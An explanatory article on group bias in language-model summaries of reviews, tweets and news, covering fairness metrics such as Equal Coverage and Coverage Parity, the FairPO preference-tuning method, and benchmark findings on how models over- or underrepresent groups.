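# Reducing group bias in AI-written summaries by preference tuning on pairs ranked for fairness

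## What are group bias in a summary and preference tuning?

Multi-document summarisation means writing one summary of several documents about the same subject, such as reviews of a product, news reports of an event or tweets about a politician. Large language models now do this on shopping sites, in search engines and on social media. The documents often disagree, and a short summary cannot include everything in them. If the model leaves out content mostly from one side, the summary has a group bias. Preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, is one way to reduce that bias.

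Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, print a typical input: eight Amazon reviews of a memory-card reader, followed by a request for a single summary of around 50 words. Three of the reviewers are content. One has a reader that takes every card he or she owns, another found it easy to install, and the third calls it fast, though without a satisfying click when the card goes in. The other five report faults, from flimsy pins to a unit that died after a few uses and took a card full of pictures with it. Suppose a model answers with this invented summary:

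> Buyers report that the CompactFlash pins bend, that the USB plug broke after one use, and that one reader stopped working and ruined a memory card and all the pictures on it. Others call the 64-card claim deceptive or wish the reader came with instructions. Some say it reads the cards they need.

A review supports every clause of the invented summary, so a check for factual errors would find none. But a shopper who reads only the summary will not learn that the device is fast or easy to install. Li and colleagues gave their raters a simple way to measure how far a summary leans toward praise or complaints. The raters list the distinct complaints and the distinct points of praise in the reviews, work out what share of each list the summary mentions, and compare the two shares. By one reasonable count, the card-reader reviews contain nine complaints and four points of praise. The invented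 summary mentions six of the complaints and one of the points of praise, so it leans negative.

Real summaries can read much the same. The FairPO paper includes one that a tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote about a hair-removal product. Only one clause mentions buyers who liked the quality and price. The rest is about bending, crookedness and pain, and the summary ends with a recommendation to avoid the product.

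A social attribute is a labelled property of each source document. For reviews the attribute is usually sentiment, which Li and colleagues take from the star rating, with four or five stars as positive, three as neutral and one or two as negative. For tweets they use political ideology (left, centre, right) or stance towards a target such as Hillary Clinton (support, against). Source documents that share a value form a group. A summary overrepresents a group if it covers that group's documents more than it covers the average document, and underrepresents the group if it covers them less.

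The labels are coarse because each review gets only one, even if it contains both praise and complaints. The reviewer who missed the click, for example, also called the reader a good product. It is also not obvious how much of the summary each group should get when the groups differ in size. Five of the eight reviewers found faults, so one could argue that complaints should take up most of the summary. Researchers have defended different answers, and a summary that is fair by one standard can be unfair by another.

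There is some evidence that a lean in a summary influences its readers. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 278 people on the AI summaries that Amazon has shown above its reviews since 2023. Participants judged four products (a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags). They read the product description, then either the AI summary or some user reviews, then the other. At each stage they rated the product and their willingness to buy it for a friend. Their ratings moved in the direction of the summary, and negative summaries moved them further than positive ones. When the summary and reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews, but they tended to underestimate how much the summary had swayed them. The researchers had rewritten real summaries to reverse their verdicts, so the summaries in the experiment were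 favourable or unfavourable on nearly every point. A milder lean like the one above probably has a smaller effect.

### Groups of sources and groups of people

"Group bias" has a second meaning, which is easy to confuse with the first because research on summaries uses both. In the card-reader case, the groups are sets of texts, and the summary is biased if it gives one set too little room. In the second meaning, the groups are groups of people, and a model is biased if it describes or addresses a woman differently from a man, or an old person differently from a young one, when the cases are otherwise the same.

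*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) had several models summarise the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority, along with a second version of each record with the gender changed. Llama 3's summaries showed no differences between the versions, but those of Google's Gemma did. Gemma described an 84-year-old Mr Smith as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, but described the matching Mrs Smith as independent despite her limitations. If care managers set priorities from such summaries, he may get help sooner than she does, even though the facts are the same. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) applied a similar test to news articles, changing the names, pronouns and titles of the people in them. The models' choice of content hardly depended on gender, but the people they wrongly added to their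 summaries were more often men.

Group bias may also affect a text's readers. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (Islam, 2026) studies messages about climate change that models wrote for different audiences. It compares 660 pairs of messages whose intended audiences differ only in being men or women, and measures how much the two versions differ in warmth, certainty and forcefulness. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) makes a related distinction between fairness to a chatbot's user, whose name may hint at gender or ethnicity, and fairness to third parties, such as job candidates the user is assessing.

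The two kinds of bias need different tests. A researcher can check whether a summary neglects the positive reviews by comparing it with its sources, since all the groups are present in one input. Checking whether a model plays down women's illnesses requires comparing its summary of Mrs Smith's record with its summary of an otherwise identical record about Mr Smith. Fixing one bias may not affect the other. A summary could balance praise and complaint perfectly and still portray its male and female reviewers differently. The main subject here is the unequal space given to groups of sources, and "group" means a set of source documents unless the text says otherwise.

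### One lopsided summary or a system that always leans

Amazon's summaries have both overstated and understated complaints. The Star's *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023), a Bloomberg report, describes a board game with an average of 4.7 stars from more than 500 shoppers. Only four reviews could be read as criticising its ease of use, yet that criticism filled about a third of the summary. The summary for a backpack with more than 21,000 ratings did not mention the straps, although over 900 customers had complained that they were poor quality. Each summary is a poor guide to its product, but a few cases that journalists picked out of several dozen cannot show whether Amazon's system favours complaints in general.

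Researchers measure fairness at two levels. Summary-level fairness is how evenly one summary represents the groups in its sources. Corpus-level fairness is whether a system avoids favouring the same group across many summaries. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which the three FairPO researchers wrote with Yusen Zhang, explains why summary-level fairness does not determine corpus-level fairness.

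Suppose two systems each summarise the reviews of 100 products. The first always leans towards the complaints. The second leans just as far, but towards the complaints for 50 products and towards the praise for the other 50. The average size of the lean is the same for both systems. If the average also includes the direction of each lean, the second system's leans cancel out, while the first system's add up.

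The first system makes every product look worse than its reviewers found it, so a shopper who reads a hundred summaries is nudged in the same direction each time. If the documents were political tweets, one side would get extra space on every topic. The second system doesn't cause this cumulative harm, but it is no better for someone who reads only one summary before buying a camera. A method that repaired only corpus-level fairness could leave every individual summary lopsided, so both levels need attention.

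A steady lean toward one group is a problem in current models. Li and colleagues tested 13 models and found that most overrepresented negative product reviews. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested 13 models on political news and found that larger models were not consistently fairer.

### Training a model on pairs

A language model can write many different summaries of the same eight reviews, and some of them are likelier to come out than others. Here is a second invented summary of the card-reader reviews:

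> Opinions are split. Some buyers say the reader installs easily, works fast and takes every card they need. Others report bent CompactFlash pins, a broken USB plug, a unit that died and ruined a memory card, a deceptive 64-card claim and no instructions.

The second summary includes the same six complaints as the first, in fewer words, and three of the four points of praise. By the raters' method, it is much fairer. Marking it as chosen and the complaint-heavy summary as rejected creates a preference pair. Preference tuning adjusts the model to make it more likely to write the chosen output and less likely to write the rejected one. The developer repeats this over many pairs, each from a different set of documents, hoping the model learns what the chosen outputs have in common and applies it to new documents.

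The rejected output only has to be worse than its partner. This makes the data easier to collect, because most people find it easier to pick the better of two summaries than to write an ideal one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an influential early system built on such choices. The researchers showed hired raters pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and released about 65,000 comparisons. They trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which summary the raters would prefer, and then trained the summarising model to score well with it. Raters preferred the tuned model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

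*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that learns directly from the pairs, without the reward model. FairPO is based on DPO.

Both approaches work whether a person or a program decides which output wins. Some developers rely on people. In the data that *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes, an expert wrote the chosen response in 91% of 5,386 pairs. Others compute the ranking. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) explains that in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, the response with the highest automatic score becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring response becomes the rejected one. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) uses three copies of a language model to grade every response, one each for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness.

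For group bias, a program ranks the summaries in each pair by a fairness score. It estimates how well each source document supports each sentence of a summary, and gives the higher score to the summary that covers the groups more evenly. Ranking by hand would be slow, because a person can judge whether a summary reads well from the summary alone, but must read all the documents behind it to judge whether it is fair. That is manageable for eight short reviews but tedious for thirty tweets, and a training set may contain a thousand such collections. The drawback of using a program is that the model learns to write whatever scores well. If the score is wrong about what a group's documents contain, or is high for summaries that readers would not call fair, training will push the model toward those errors too.

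FairPO (Fair Preference Optimization) is a version of DPO for multi-document summarisation. The developer removes some of the source documents to produce contrasting summaries, pairs the fairest summary with the least fair, and weights each of the two by its effect on corpus-level fairness. Li and colleagues presented the method in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Vienna. *FairPO* by Mondal, Varmora and colleagues (2025) introduced an unrelated method of the same name for multi-label classification (giving one item several labels at once).

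## How can the fairness of a summary be scored?

FairPO depends on a program that ranks summaries by fairness, so the developer needs a way to score fairness numerically. An obvious way is to compare each group's share of the reviews with its share of the summary. If two thirds of the reviews are positive, about two thirds of the summary should come from positive reviews. Researchers call this standard Proportional Representation, and most early work on fair summaries used some version of it.

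Shares are easy to count in an extractive summary, which consists of sentences copied from the sources. As Shandilya, Dash and colleagues explain in *Fairness for Whom?* (2021), the standard makes a sentence's chance of selection independent of the group that wrote it. But a language model writes new sentences, so a program must first estimate how much of the summary came from each group. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, do this with BARTScore, a language model's estimate of how well one text follows from another. They gather all of a group's source text, score the summary against it, and convert the scores for the different groups into shares that add up to one:

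$$p_y=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{score}(x_1,y),\dots,\mathrm{score}(x_r,y)\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the text of group $k$, $y$ is the summary and $r$ is the number of groups. The softmax function has a setting that controls how far apart the shares end up, and Zhang and colleagues chose the value that best fitted human annotators' counts. They then compare each group's share of the summary, $p_y(k)$, with its share of the sources, $p_x(k)$, and average the shortfalls:

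$$\mathrm{UER}=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r}\max\big(0,\;p_x(k)-p_y(k)\big)$$

UER stands for Unfair Error Rate. Zhang and colleagues also use a pass-or-fail version, in which a summary fails if any group's share of it is below 80% of that group's share of the sources.

### What is wrong with counting shares?

One of Li and colleagues' two objections to Proportional Representation is that it doesn't allow for redundancy. Suppose 67% of a product's reviews are positive and mostly discuss topics A and B, while the other 33% are negative and divide evenly among topics D, E, F and G. A summary that keeps to the two-to-one ratio has to give most of its space to praise, but the positive reviews have only two main topics, so it mentions topic A twice. A summary that mentioned each topic once and covered about the same proportion of what each side said would be better, but Proportional Representation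 scores the repetitive one as fairer.

Words like "most" and "a few" add to the problem. The short sentence "Most guests love the view" can represent fifty hotel reviews, so its share of the summary is a poor guide to how many reviewers it represents.

Li and colleagues also object that a system's average score hides a consistent bias towards one group. They therefore proposed two scores, Equal Coverage for single summaries and Coverage Parity for whole systems.

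### Equal Coverage, step by step

Under Equal Coverage, a program estimates how much of the summary each source document supports. The summary is fair if the average estimate is the same in every group.

The program first splits the summary into single facts, because one sentence can combine points from several reviews. Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to split the summaries and remove phrases such as "the articles say". Splitting can produce near-duplicates, so if two facts entail each other with a probability above 0.95, the program keeps only one.

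Next, it cuts each document into chunks of at most 100 words. An entailment model estimates the probability that each chunk supports each fact. Li and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, trained on a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. They chose the chunk size by checking how often the model could trace a summary sentence to a source. For GPT-3.5's summaries, it succeeded 88% of the time with 100-word chunks, 80% with single sentences and 72% with 400-word chunks. Chunk size matters mainly for news articles, since the reviews average 40 words and the tweets are even shorter.

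One supporting passage is enough, so the program takes the highest probability among a document's chunks. If $d_{i,l}$ is chunk $l$ of document $d_i$, and $s_j$ is a fact in the summary, then

$$p(d_i,s_j)=\max_{l}\;p(d_{i,l},s_j)$$

If the summary $S$ contains $m$ facts, the document's coverage probability is the average over all of them:

$$p(d_i,s)=\frac{p(d_i,s_1)+p(d_i,s_2)+\dots+p(d_i,s_m)}{m}$$

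The program averages this figure over the documents in each group, $D_k$, and over all the documents, $D$:

$$p(d,s\mid a=k)=\frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{d_i\in D_k}p(d_i,s)\qquad\qquad p(d,s)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d_i\in D}p(d_i,s)$$

Equal Coverage (EC) is the average distance between the $K$ group figures and the overall figure:

$$EC(D,S)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\,p(d,s)-p(d,s\mid a=k)\,\big|$$

An EC score of zero means that the summary covers every group equally well. Li and colleagues score a system by averaging EC over all its summaries.

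Suppose a kettle has four positive reviews, which all say that it boils fast, and two negative reviews, one about a leaking lid and one about a handle that gets hot. The summary contains two facts: the kettle boils fast, and the lid leaks. Suppose also that the entailment model gives 0.9 when a review supports a fact and 0 otherwise.

| Source | "Boils fast" | "Lid leaks" | Coverage probability |
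|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four positive reviews | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Negative review about the lid | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Negative review about the handle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overall average is (5 × 0.45 + 0) / 6 = 0.375. The positive reviews average 0.45, which is 0.075 above the overall average, and the negative reviews average 0.225, which is 0.15 below it. EC is the mean of these two distances, (0.075 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.1125.

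Whether the kettle summary is fair depends on the standard. Under Proportional Representation, it gives too little weight to the positive reviews, which make up two thirds of the sources but get only half of the facts. If each side should get the same amount of space, it is balanced. Under Equal Coverage, it gives too little weight to the negative reviews, because "boils fast" covers all four positive reviews while "lid leaks" covers only one of the two negative ones. Adding the hot handle as a third fact would give all six reviews a coverage probability of 0.3 and lower EC to zero, even though two of the three facts would then be complaints.

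To find out what counts as a large score, Li and colleagues built summaries from source sentences chosen to make EC as low or as high as they could. For sets of eight Amazon reviews, the scores ranged from 0.017 to 0.251, and sentences picked at random scored 0.062. For tweets supporting or opposing a target, the range was only 0.003 to 0.072. Scores from different kinds of text are therefore not comparable, since an EC of 0.06 would be ordinary for the reviews but close to the worst possible for the tweets. In their FairPO results, Li and colleagues multiply the scores by 100, which would make the kettle's score 11.25.

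### Coverage Parity

Equal Coverage records the size of each group's gap but drops the sign, so it cannot show whether a system keeps favouring the same side. Coverage Parity (CP) keeps the sign until the end. For every document, the program takes the difference between its coverage probability and the average for its own document set:

$$c(d_i)=p(d_i,s)-p(d,s)$$

It then pools these differences across the whole test corpus $G$. If $C_k$ contains the differences for every document in group $k$, and $\mathbb{E}(C_k)$ is their average, then

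$$CP(G)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\,\mathbb{E}(C_k)\,\big|$$

The sign of $\mathbb{E}(C_k)$ shows whether the system tends to overrepresent group $k$ or underrepresent it.

A second product, a toaster, has reviews that mirror the kettle's. Four negative reviews say that it burns the bread. One positive review praises its looks and another praises its crumb tray. The summary says that the toaster burns the bread and looks good. The toaster's EC is 0.1125, the same as the kettle's, so the average EC is also 0.1125. But the differences for the positive reviews add up to +0.3 for the kettle and −0.3 for the toaster. These cancel, as do the differences for the negative reviews, so CP is 0.

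Both summaries covered the majority side well and the minority side badly. CP is still 0 because the minority side was negative for the kettle and positive for the toaster. A system that always neglects the minority could therefore get a perfect CP if each side is in the minority equally often, and only EC would detect the problem.

CP also changes with the mix of test cases. Two sets like the kettle's and one like the toaster's would give a CP of 0.034, though the system behaves the same way in each. Li and colleagues found that almost all the models they tested on Amazon reviews favoured whichever sentiment dominated the set. They therefore used equal numbers of sets dominated by each label. This makes their CP figures easier to interpret but less representative of a site where most reviews are positive.

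### Do the scores agree with people?

To compare Equal Coverage with Proportional Representation, Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise sets of eight Amazon reviews, none of them neutral. They randomly selected 25 summaries on which the two scores disagreed. Three annotators from Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each summary as leaning negative, fair or leaning positive. The ratings fitted Equal Coverage better for 17 summaries and Proportional Representation better for 8. The annotators agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

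Li and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but 25 summaries is a small sample. If the two scores were equally good, Equal Coverage would still do better on at least 17 of the 25 about one time in nineteen.

The annotators' instructions are a bigger limitation. Annotators had to use the counting method from the card-reader example and judge a summary fair if it covered about equal shares of the complaints and the praise. That rule already discounts repetition, since four reviewers who say that a kettle boils fast make only one distinct point. So the result is evidence that Equal Coverage implements this idea of fairness better than Proportional Representation does, but not that shoppers would choose the same idea if nobody gave them a rule. Li and colleagues conclude only that Equal Coverage aligns more with "our definition of fairness".

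For Coverage Parity, they used bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing new samples from the same data, to generate 5,000 groups of samples, and checked which sentiment came out ahead in each. Coverage Parity matched the annotators' judgements in 95% of the groups, while Zhang and colleagues' second-order fairness, a corpus-level score built on Proportional Representation, matched them in 5%. This contrast is less impressive than it looks because resampling adds no new human judgements, so the 5,000 groups still represent a small number of summaries by one model of one kind of text.

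Both scores also depend on the entailment model. Li and colleagues recomputed them with DeBERTa and ALBERT in place of RoBERTa, and compared the rankings of the language models they were testing. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For Equal Coverage, the correlations were between 0.88 and 0.95 on Amazon reviews but only between 0.47 and 0.58 on the tweets for and against a target. For Coverage Parity, they were above 0.5 on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, the tweets with left, centre and right labels, RoBERTa's ranking had a correlation of −0.13 with DeBERTa's and 0.01 with ALBERT's.

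One likely reason is that the language models scored almost the same on those tweets. Their CP scores were all between 0.003 and 0.007, so small errors could change their ranking. Still, a claim that one model treats left and right more evenly than another could depend on which entailment model the researcher used. Li and colleagues also knew of no dataset for checking an entailment model's accuracy on reviews or tweets.

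Changing the standard matters even more than changing the entailment model. Li and colleagues correlated the Equal Coverage and Proportional Representation scores of individual summaries for four language models on five datasets. The highest of the 20 correlations was 0.32, and most were close to zero. A developer who switched standards would therefore often train the model towards different summaries.

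### How much room should a one-in-eight view get?

If seven of eight buyers like a heater and the eighth reports that its plug melted, proportional representation would give the melted plug about an eighth of the summary, while equal representation would give it half.

The best argument for proportional coverage is that readers take the space given to a point as a sign of how common it is. If half of the summary is about melted plugs, a shopper may conclude that the heater is dangerous more often than not. Amazon's summary for the board game carried the same risk because it dwelt on a handful of critical reviews. Zhang and colleagues use proportional shares in their experiments because a summary is supposed to compress its sources while keeping their distribution. However, they say they do not consider this definition more important than others.

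One can also argue on democratic grounds that every contributor should count equally. Researchers on online deliberation, where many people submit opinions on a public question, have turned this idea into formal rules. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) considers how to choose a few opinions to represent all the participants. One of its conditions is that each chosen opinion must represent about the same number of people. If an opinion held by ten people got as much space as one held by seventy, each of the ten would have seven times as much say as each of the seventy.

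*Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) applies a related test to a summary of public statements. It assigns each selected statement a price, which its supporters share. An even split would be about 0.13 per person. Under one method of dividing the price, the average share was 0.29 for statements on education and youth but 0.12 for those on infrastructure and transport. The researchers had also found this imbalance by labelling the topics by hand.

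One argument for equal coverage is that the proportions of views in the source texts may be skewed. People who write reviews or tweets are not a random sample of buyers or voters, and an organised campaign can multiply one side's posts. A summary that copies the proportions also copies these distortions. Shandilya and colleagues trace equal representation to the moral principle that undeserved inequalities call for redress. In politics, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) lists equal voice among the values that models should uphold, and argues that models should represent minority views faithfully even when aggregating towards a majority position.

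The minority view may also be the most useful thing in the sources. After one buyer has said that the heater is warm, six more who agree tell the shopper little, but a single report of a melted plug is worth knowing about. Giving that report as much space as the praise seems unlikely to mislead readers if the summary includes the number, as in "One buyer's plug melted." Equal space works less well when the lone view is false, because it makes a mistake look like one side of a live debate.

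Despite its name, Equal Coverage sometimes rewards proportional rather than equal representation. It compares the average document in each group, so its score depends on how much the majority repeats itself. If all seven happy buyers say only that the heater is warm, a summary with one fact about the warmth and one about the lone complaint, the plug, gets a perfect score. If the seven praise seven different things, so that each fact fits exactly one review, the score is perfect only when the complaint gets its proportional share of one fact in eight.

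In the second case, Equal Coverage gives very short summaries a better score for leaving out the melted plug. With the same 0.9 for every match, a summary of three facts scores 0.064 without the plug and 0.107 with it, where lower is better. With four facts the two options tie, and with five or more, including the plug scores better. A 50-word summary can easily hold more than four facts (the balanced card-reader summary made nine points), so leaving out the plug should rarely score better. But how well Equal Coverage protects minority views still depends on the length of the summary.

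There is little evidence about what readers consider fair. Shandilya and colleagues asked six people to judge 15-tweet summaries. The researchers had selected the tweets from a set of 50 to make some summaries more lopsided than others. For tweets about the 2016 US election, the readers mostly called the balanced summaries very fair and the lopsided ones very unfair, although they weren't told which side each tweet was on. For tweets about the MeToo movement, their ratings had no relation to the balance between male and female authors. The readers explained those ratings mainly by how well the summary represented the different opinions.

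Each set of 50 tweets was split as evenly as possible between the groups, so equal and proportional representation required the same share for each group. The study therefore cannot show which standard readers prefer. It does suggest that readers care about how groups are represented when the groups hold different opinions, and that a gender label may be a poor guide to whether opinions differ.

Shandilya and colleagues then scored the opinions directly. Their annotators listed every distinct opinion in the tweets and rated how well each summary represented it. The researchers measured the inequality among those ratings with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. The coefficient correlated with the fraction of readers who called a summary very unfair, at between 0.74 and 0.94. But the method takes a lot of human work, and the same six people gave both the opinion ratings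 and the fairness judgments.

Researchers still use both equal and proportional representation as standards of fairness. *Less Is More?* (2025) says that a fair model represents groups "equally or proportionally to their population", without choosing between them. *When Bigger Isn't Better* scores each separately. For equal representation, a classifier labels each sentence of the summary as left, centre or right, and the score is the gap between the most and least common labels. For proportional representation, the score is the distance between the political mix of the sources and that of the summary. Reporting both scores is sensible in an evaluation, but a developer making preference pairs needs one winner per pair, and so has to choose a standard or decide how to combine them.

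### Other ways to score a summary

A simpler score, the Fairness Gap, does not use entailment. *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (2024) uses it for tweets in different dialects. It measures how similar in meaning the summary is to each group's texts and subtracts the lowest similarity from the highest. Its weakness is that similar texts can disagree, as "the lid never leaks" and "the lid leaks" do. *EquiSumm* (2026) gives a summary of tweets a positive score if it leans towards content associated with women, a negative score if it leans towards content associated with men, and zero if it is balanced.

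FairSummEval, a metric from June 2026, estimates how fairly a model-written summary represents diverse social groups. In its developer's experiments, it outperformed the metrics already in use.

In some settings, it also matters whether a summary attributes views to the right people. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) extracts what a summary of a debate attributes to each speaker, and scores omissions separately from false attributions. The partisan differences it found were mainly omissions. Equal Coverage could not distinguish the two kinds of error because it only checks whether some source supports a fact. A summary that attributed one member's argument to another could still score well.

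*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) comes closest to asking the contributors themselves. Its researchers recruited 4,500 people in the United States, who each wrote an opinion on one of ten public questions. Each person then read a model's summary of other people's opinions and rated, among other things, how well it captured their own. The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict these ratings. On held-out cases, its predictions correlated with the human ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose language model they tried as a judge. This is a clear improvement, but any single prediction could still be far from the person's actual rating.

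The researchers then used DeliberationJudge to see how summaries treat minority opinions. They collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI has changed people's lives. People who thought most Americans disagreed with them got lower scores for representation, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. A program also picked out opinions that were unusual for their stance or topic, such as support for tariffs on the ground that they restart conversations about race. Those opinions scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. When the researchers split the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes, the difference shrank to 0.002 or less, so group size does not explain the gap.

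Equal Coverage with stance labels could easily miss unusual opinions. It would put the person who links tariffs to race in the same group as everyone who supports tariffs to protect jobs. That group's average coverage could match the overall average even if the summary ignored the unusual argument.

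## How unfair are untuned models, and does prompting for fairness help?

Li and colleagues used Equal Coverage (EC) and Coverage Parity (CP) to test 13 language models from 2023 and 2024, all versions of GPT, Claude, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Newer models have replaced most of them, but FairPO tunes some models of the same generation, such as Llama 3.1, so the results show the faults that tuning has to correct.

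Each model summarised 300 sets of documents from each of five collections. One contained the Amazon reviews, in sets of eight. Two contained tweets, one in sets of 20 with left, centre and right labels and the other in sets of 30 for or against a target. The last two contained news articles, in sets of four to eight. In one, the labels gave the political ideology, and in the other, the articles supported or disputed a claim, such as that the singer Robert Plant had torn up a contract for a Led Zeppelin reunion. The summaries were about 50 words for reviews and tweets and 100 for news.

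The table compares the models with the summaries that Li and colleagues built from random or specially chosen source sentences.

| Documents | EC of the 13 models | EC of random sentences | Lowest and highest EC from chosen sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, by sentiment | 0.068 to 0.088 | 0.062 | 0.017, 0.251 |
| Tweets, by ideology | 0.043 to 0.048 | 0.028 | 0.016, 0.133 |
| Tweets, by stance | 0.025 to 0.034 | 0.013 | 0.003, 0.072 |
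| News, by ideology | 0.078 to 0.127 | 0.078 | 0.015, 0.302 |
| News, by stance | 0.112 to 0.142 | 0.018 | 0.010, 0.358 |

No model beat the random sentences, and only GPT-3.5 tied with them, on news labelled by ideology. The comparison probably favours the random sentences, though. A sentence copied from one review often has little support in the other seven, so all the coverage probabilities are low, which leaves little room for a gap between groups. A language model writes more general sentences that several reviews support, so its gaps can be larger even if its choice of content is no more one-sided.

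The lowest unfairness scores in the table are better evidence that the models could improve. On the Amazon reviews, the best model, Mixtral, scored four times as high as the fairest extracts. The extracts were otherwise decent summaries. On a standard test set, they scored 32.3 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, compared with 29.9 to 33.4 for five established extraction methods.

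Which model was fairest depends on the score. Across the five collections, Gemma 2 27B did best on EC and Llama 2 70B did best on CP. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.) Li and colleagues call Claude 3 Sonnet the fairest, and it has the best average of the two scores. Larger models were usually fairer than smaller models from the same family, but GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 on CP, and Llama 3.1 70B did worse than Llama 3.1 8B on EC.

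### Which side do the summaries favour?

On the Amazon reviews, all 13 models overrepresented negative reviews the most. Eleven models underrepresented positive reviews the most, and the other two underrepresented neutral reviews the most. The overall lean was small, with CP between 0.008 and 0.022. This was far below the EC scores, so most of the imbalance in individual summaries cancelled out across products.

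On political texts, the direction of the models' lean changed with the type of text. All 13 models overrepresented left-leaning tweets. On news, ten favoured right-leaning articles most, and three favoured centrist ones. Similarly, all 13 favoured tweets that supported a target but news articles that disputed a claim. A fixed political preference in the models would not explain this, so something about the texts must matter, though Li and colleagues don't identify what. The lean on the left, centre and right tweets was tiny, and these are the tweets on which the entailment models disagreed about which language model was fairest.

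Which group is in the majority clearly affects the lean. Li and colleagues published a breakdown for six models on the Amazon reviews. When most of the reviews were negative, Gemma 2 27B's coverage of the negative reviews was 4.2 percentage points above the average for the set, and its coverage of the positive ones was 7.6 points below. When most were positive, its coverage of the positive reviews was 0.4 points above average and its coverage of the negative ones was 0.5 points below. Gemma favoured the majority both times, but it underrepresented positive reviews in the minority much more than negative ones. Four of the other five models also covered positive minorities worse than negative ones, and GPT-3.5 overrepresented negative minorities.

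The exception was Llama 2 70B, which neglected positive minorities by 3.4 points and negative minorities by 4.9. These errors largely cancel, as they did for the kettle and the toaster, which partly explains why Llama 2 70B had the best CP of all the models on the reviews.

The breakdown also suggests that the lean towards complaints would be weaker on a real shopping site than in the test, where each kind of majority was equally common. If most products on a site have mostly positive reviews, these models would give complaints roughly their fair share of coverage, or slightly less. The lean would mainly affect products that buyers dislike, making them sound worse than the reviews do.

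### Political news and model size

*When Bigger Isn't Better*, from April 2026, covers 13 newer models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. It introduces FairNews, a dataset built from 742 English-language articles about 181 events. Every event has at least one article each from left-wing, centrist and right-wing publishers. The political labels come from AllSides, which rates publishers rather than articles, so a balanced report in a partisan newspaper still counts as partisan.

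The researchers gave each model equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles and used a classifier to estimate the political mix of the summaries. An even-handed summary would be one-third centrist, but the centrist share was 4% to 22%. The direction of the partisan lean varied by model. Gemma 3 27B's summaries were 66% right-leaning, while those of the smallest Qwen model were 54% left-leaning.

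Classification errors may account for some of the missing centrist content. Centrist articles often report plain facts that partisan articles also contain, and sentences stating those facts are hard to classify by political leaning.

FairNews measures fairness in five ways. Two are the equal and proportional representation scores described earlier. The other three are the share of sentences with a neutral tone, the share of the people and organisations in the sources that the summary names, and how closely the summary's sentiment towards the most frequently named ones matches that of the sources.

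Medium-sized models often did best. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3 8B each had the best score in their family on four of the five measures. But Gemma 3 12B and the largest Qwen model were each the best in their family on equal representation and the worst on proportional representation, so their fairness ranking depends on which standard a developer chooses. Together with the exceptions that Li and colleagues found, these results make size a poor guide to fairness.

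Pruning a trained model, which means removing parameters that seem unimportant to save memory and computing power, can make its summaries less fair. *Less Is More?* tested this on three models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, using product reviews and political tweets. Removing more parameters generally reduced fairness, sometimes with little loss of summary quality.

The researchers also developed their own pruning method, which removes parameters that respond weakly to the input but strongly affect the output. It ranked first among five methods when people compared 100 pairs of summaries for fairness, but the ratings imply that people would prefer its summaries to the last-placed method's only about 64% of the time. A developer who tests a full model and then releases a pruned one should test the pruned model too.

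### Bias towards the people described

A summary could score well on all these tests of source groups and still describe men and women differently. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models for this bias using the method from *Bias in News Summarization*, which changes the gender of people in news articles. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is fairer. Llama 3.2 3B scored highest at 0.75, followed by DeepSeek V3 at 0.64. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.43, and GPT-4.1 scored lowest at 0.30, well below the smaller GPT-4.1 mini at 0.54.

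Claude 4 Sonnet nevertheless had the best overall score in *HALF*, which combines 12 tests in areas such as medicine, law and recruitment. A model's general record on fairness therefore can't replace testing its summaries.

Mekky and colleagues treat bias in news summaries as a mild harm and give it a third of the weight of bias in medical decisions. They add that the right weight depends on how people use the model. The harm could be serious in summaries of care records, which Rickman studied. Rickman's study included Llama 3 and Gemma, both from 2024, and two models from 2019, Meta's BART and Google's T5.

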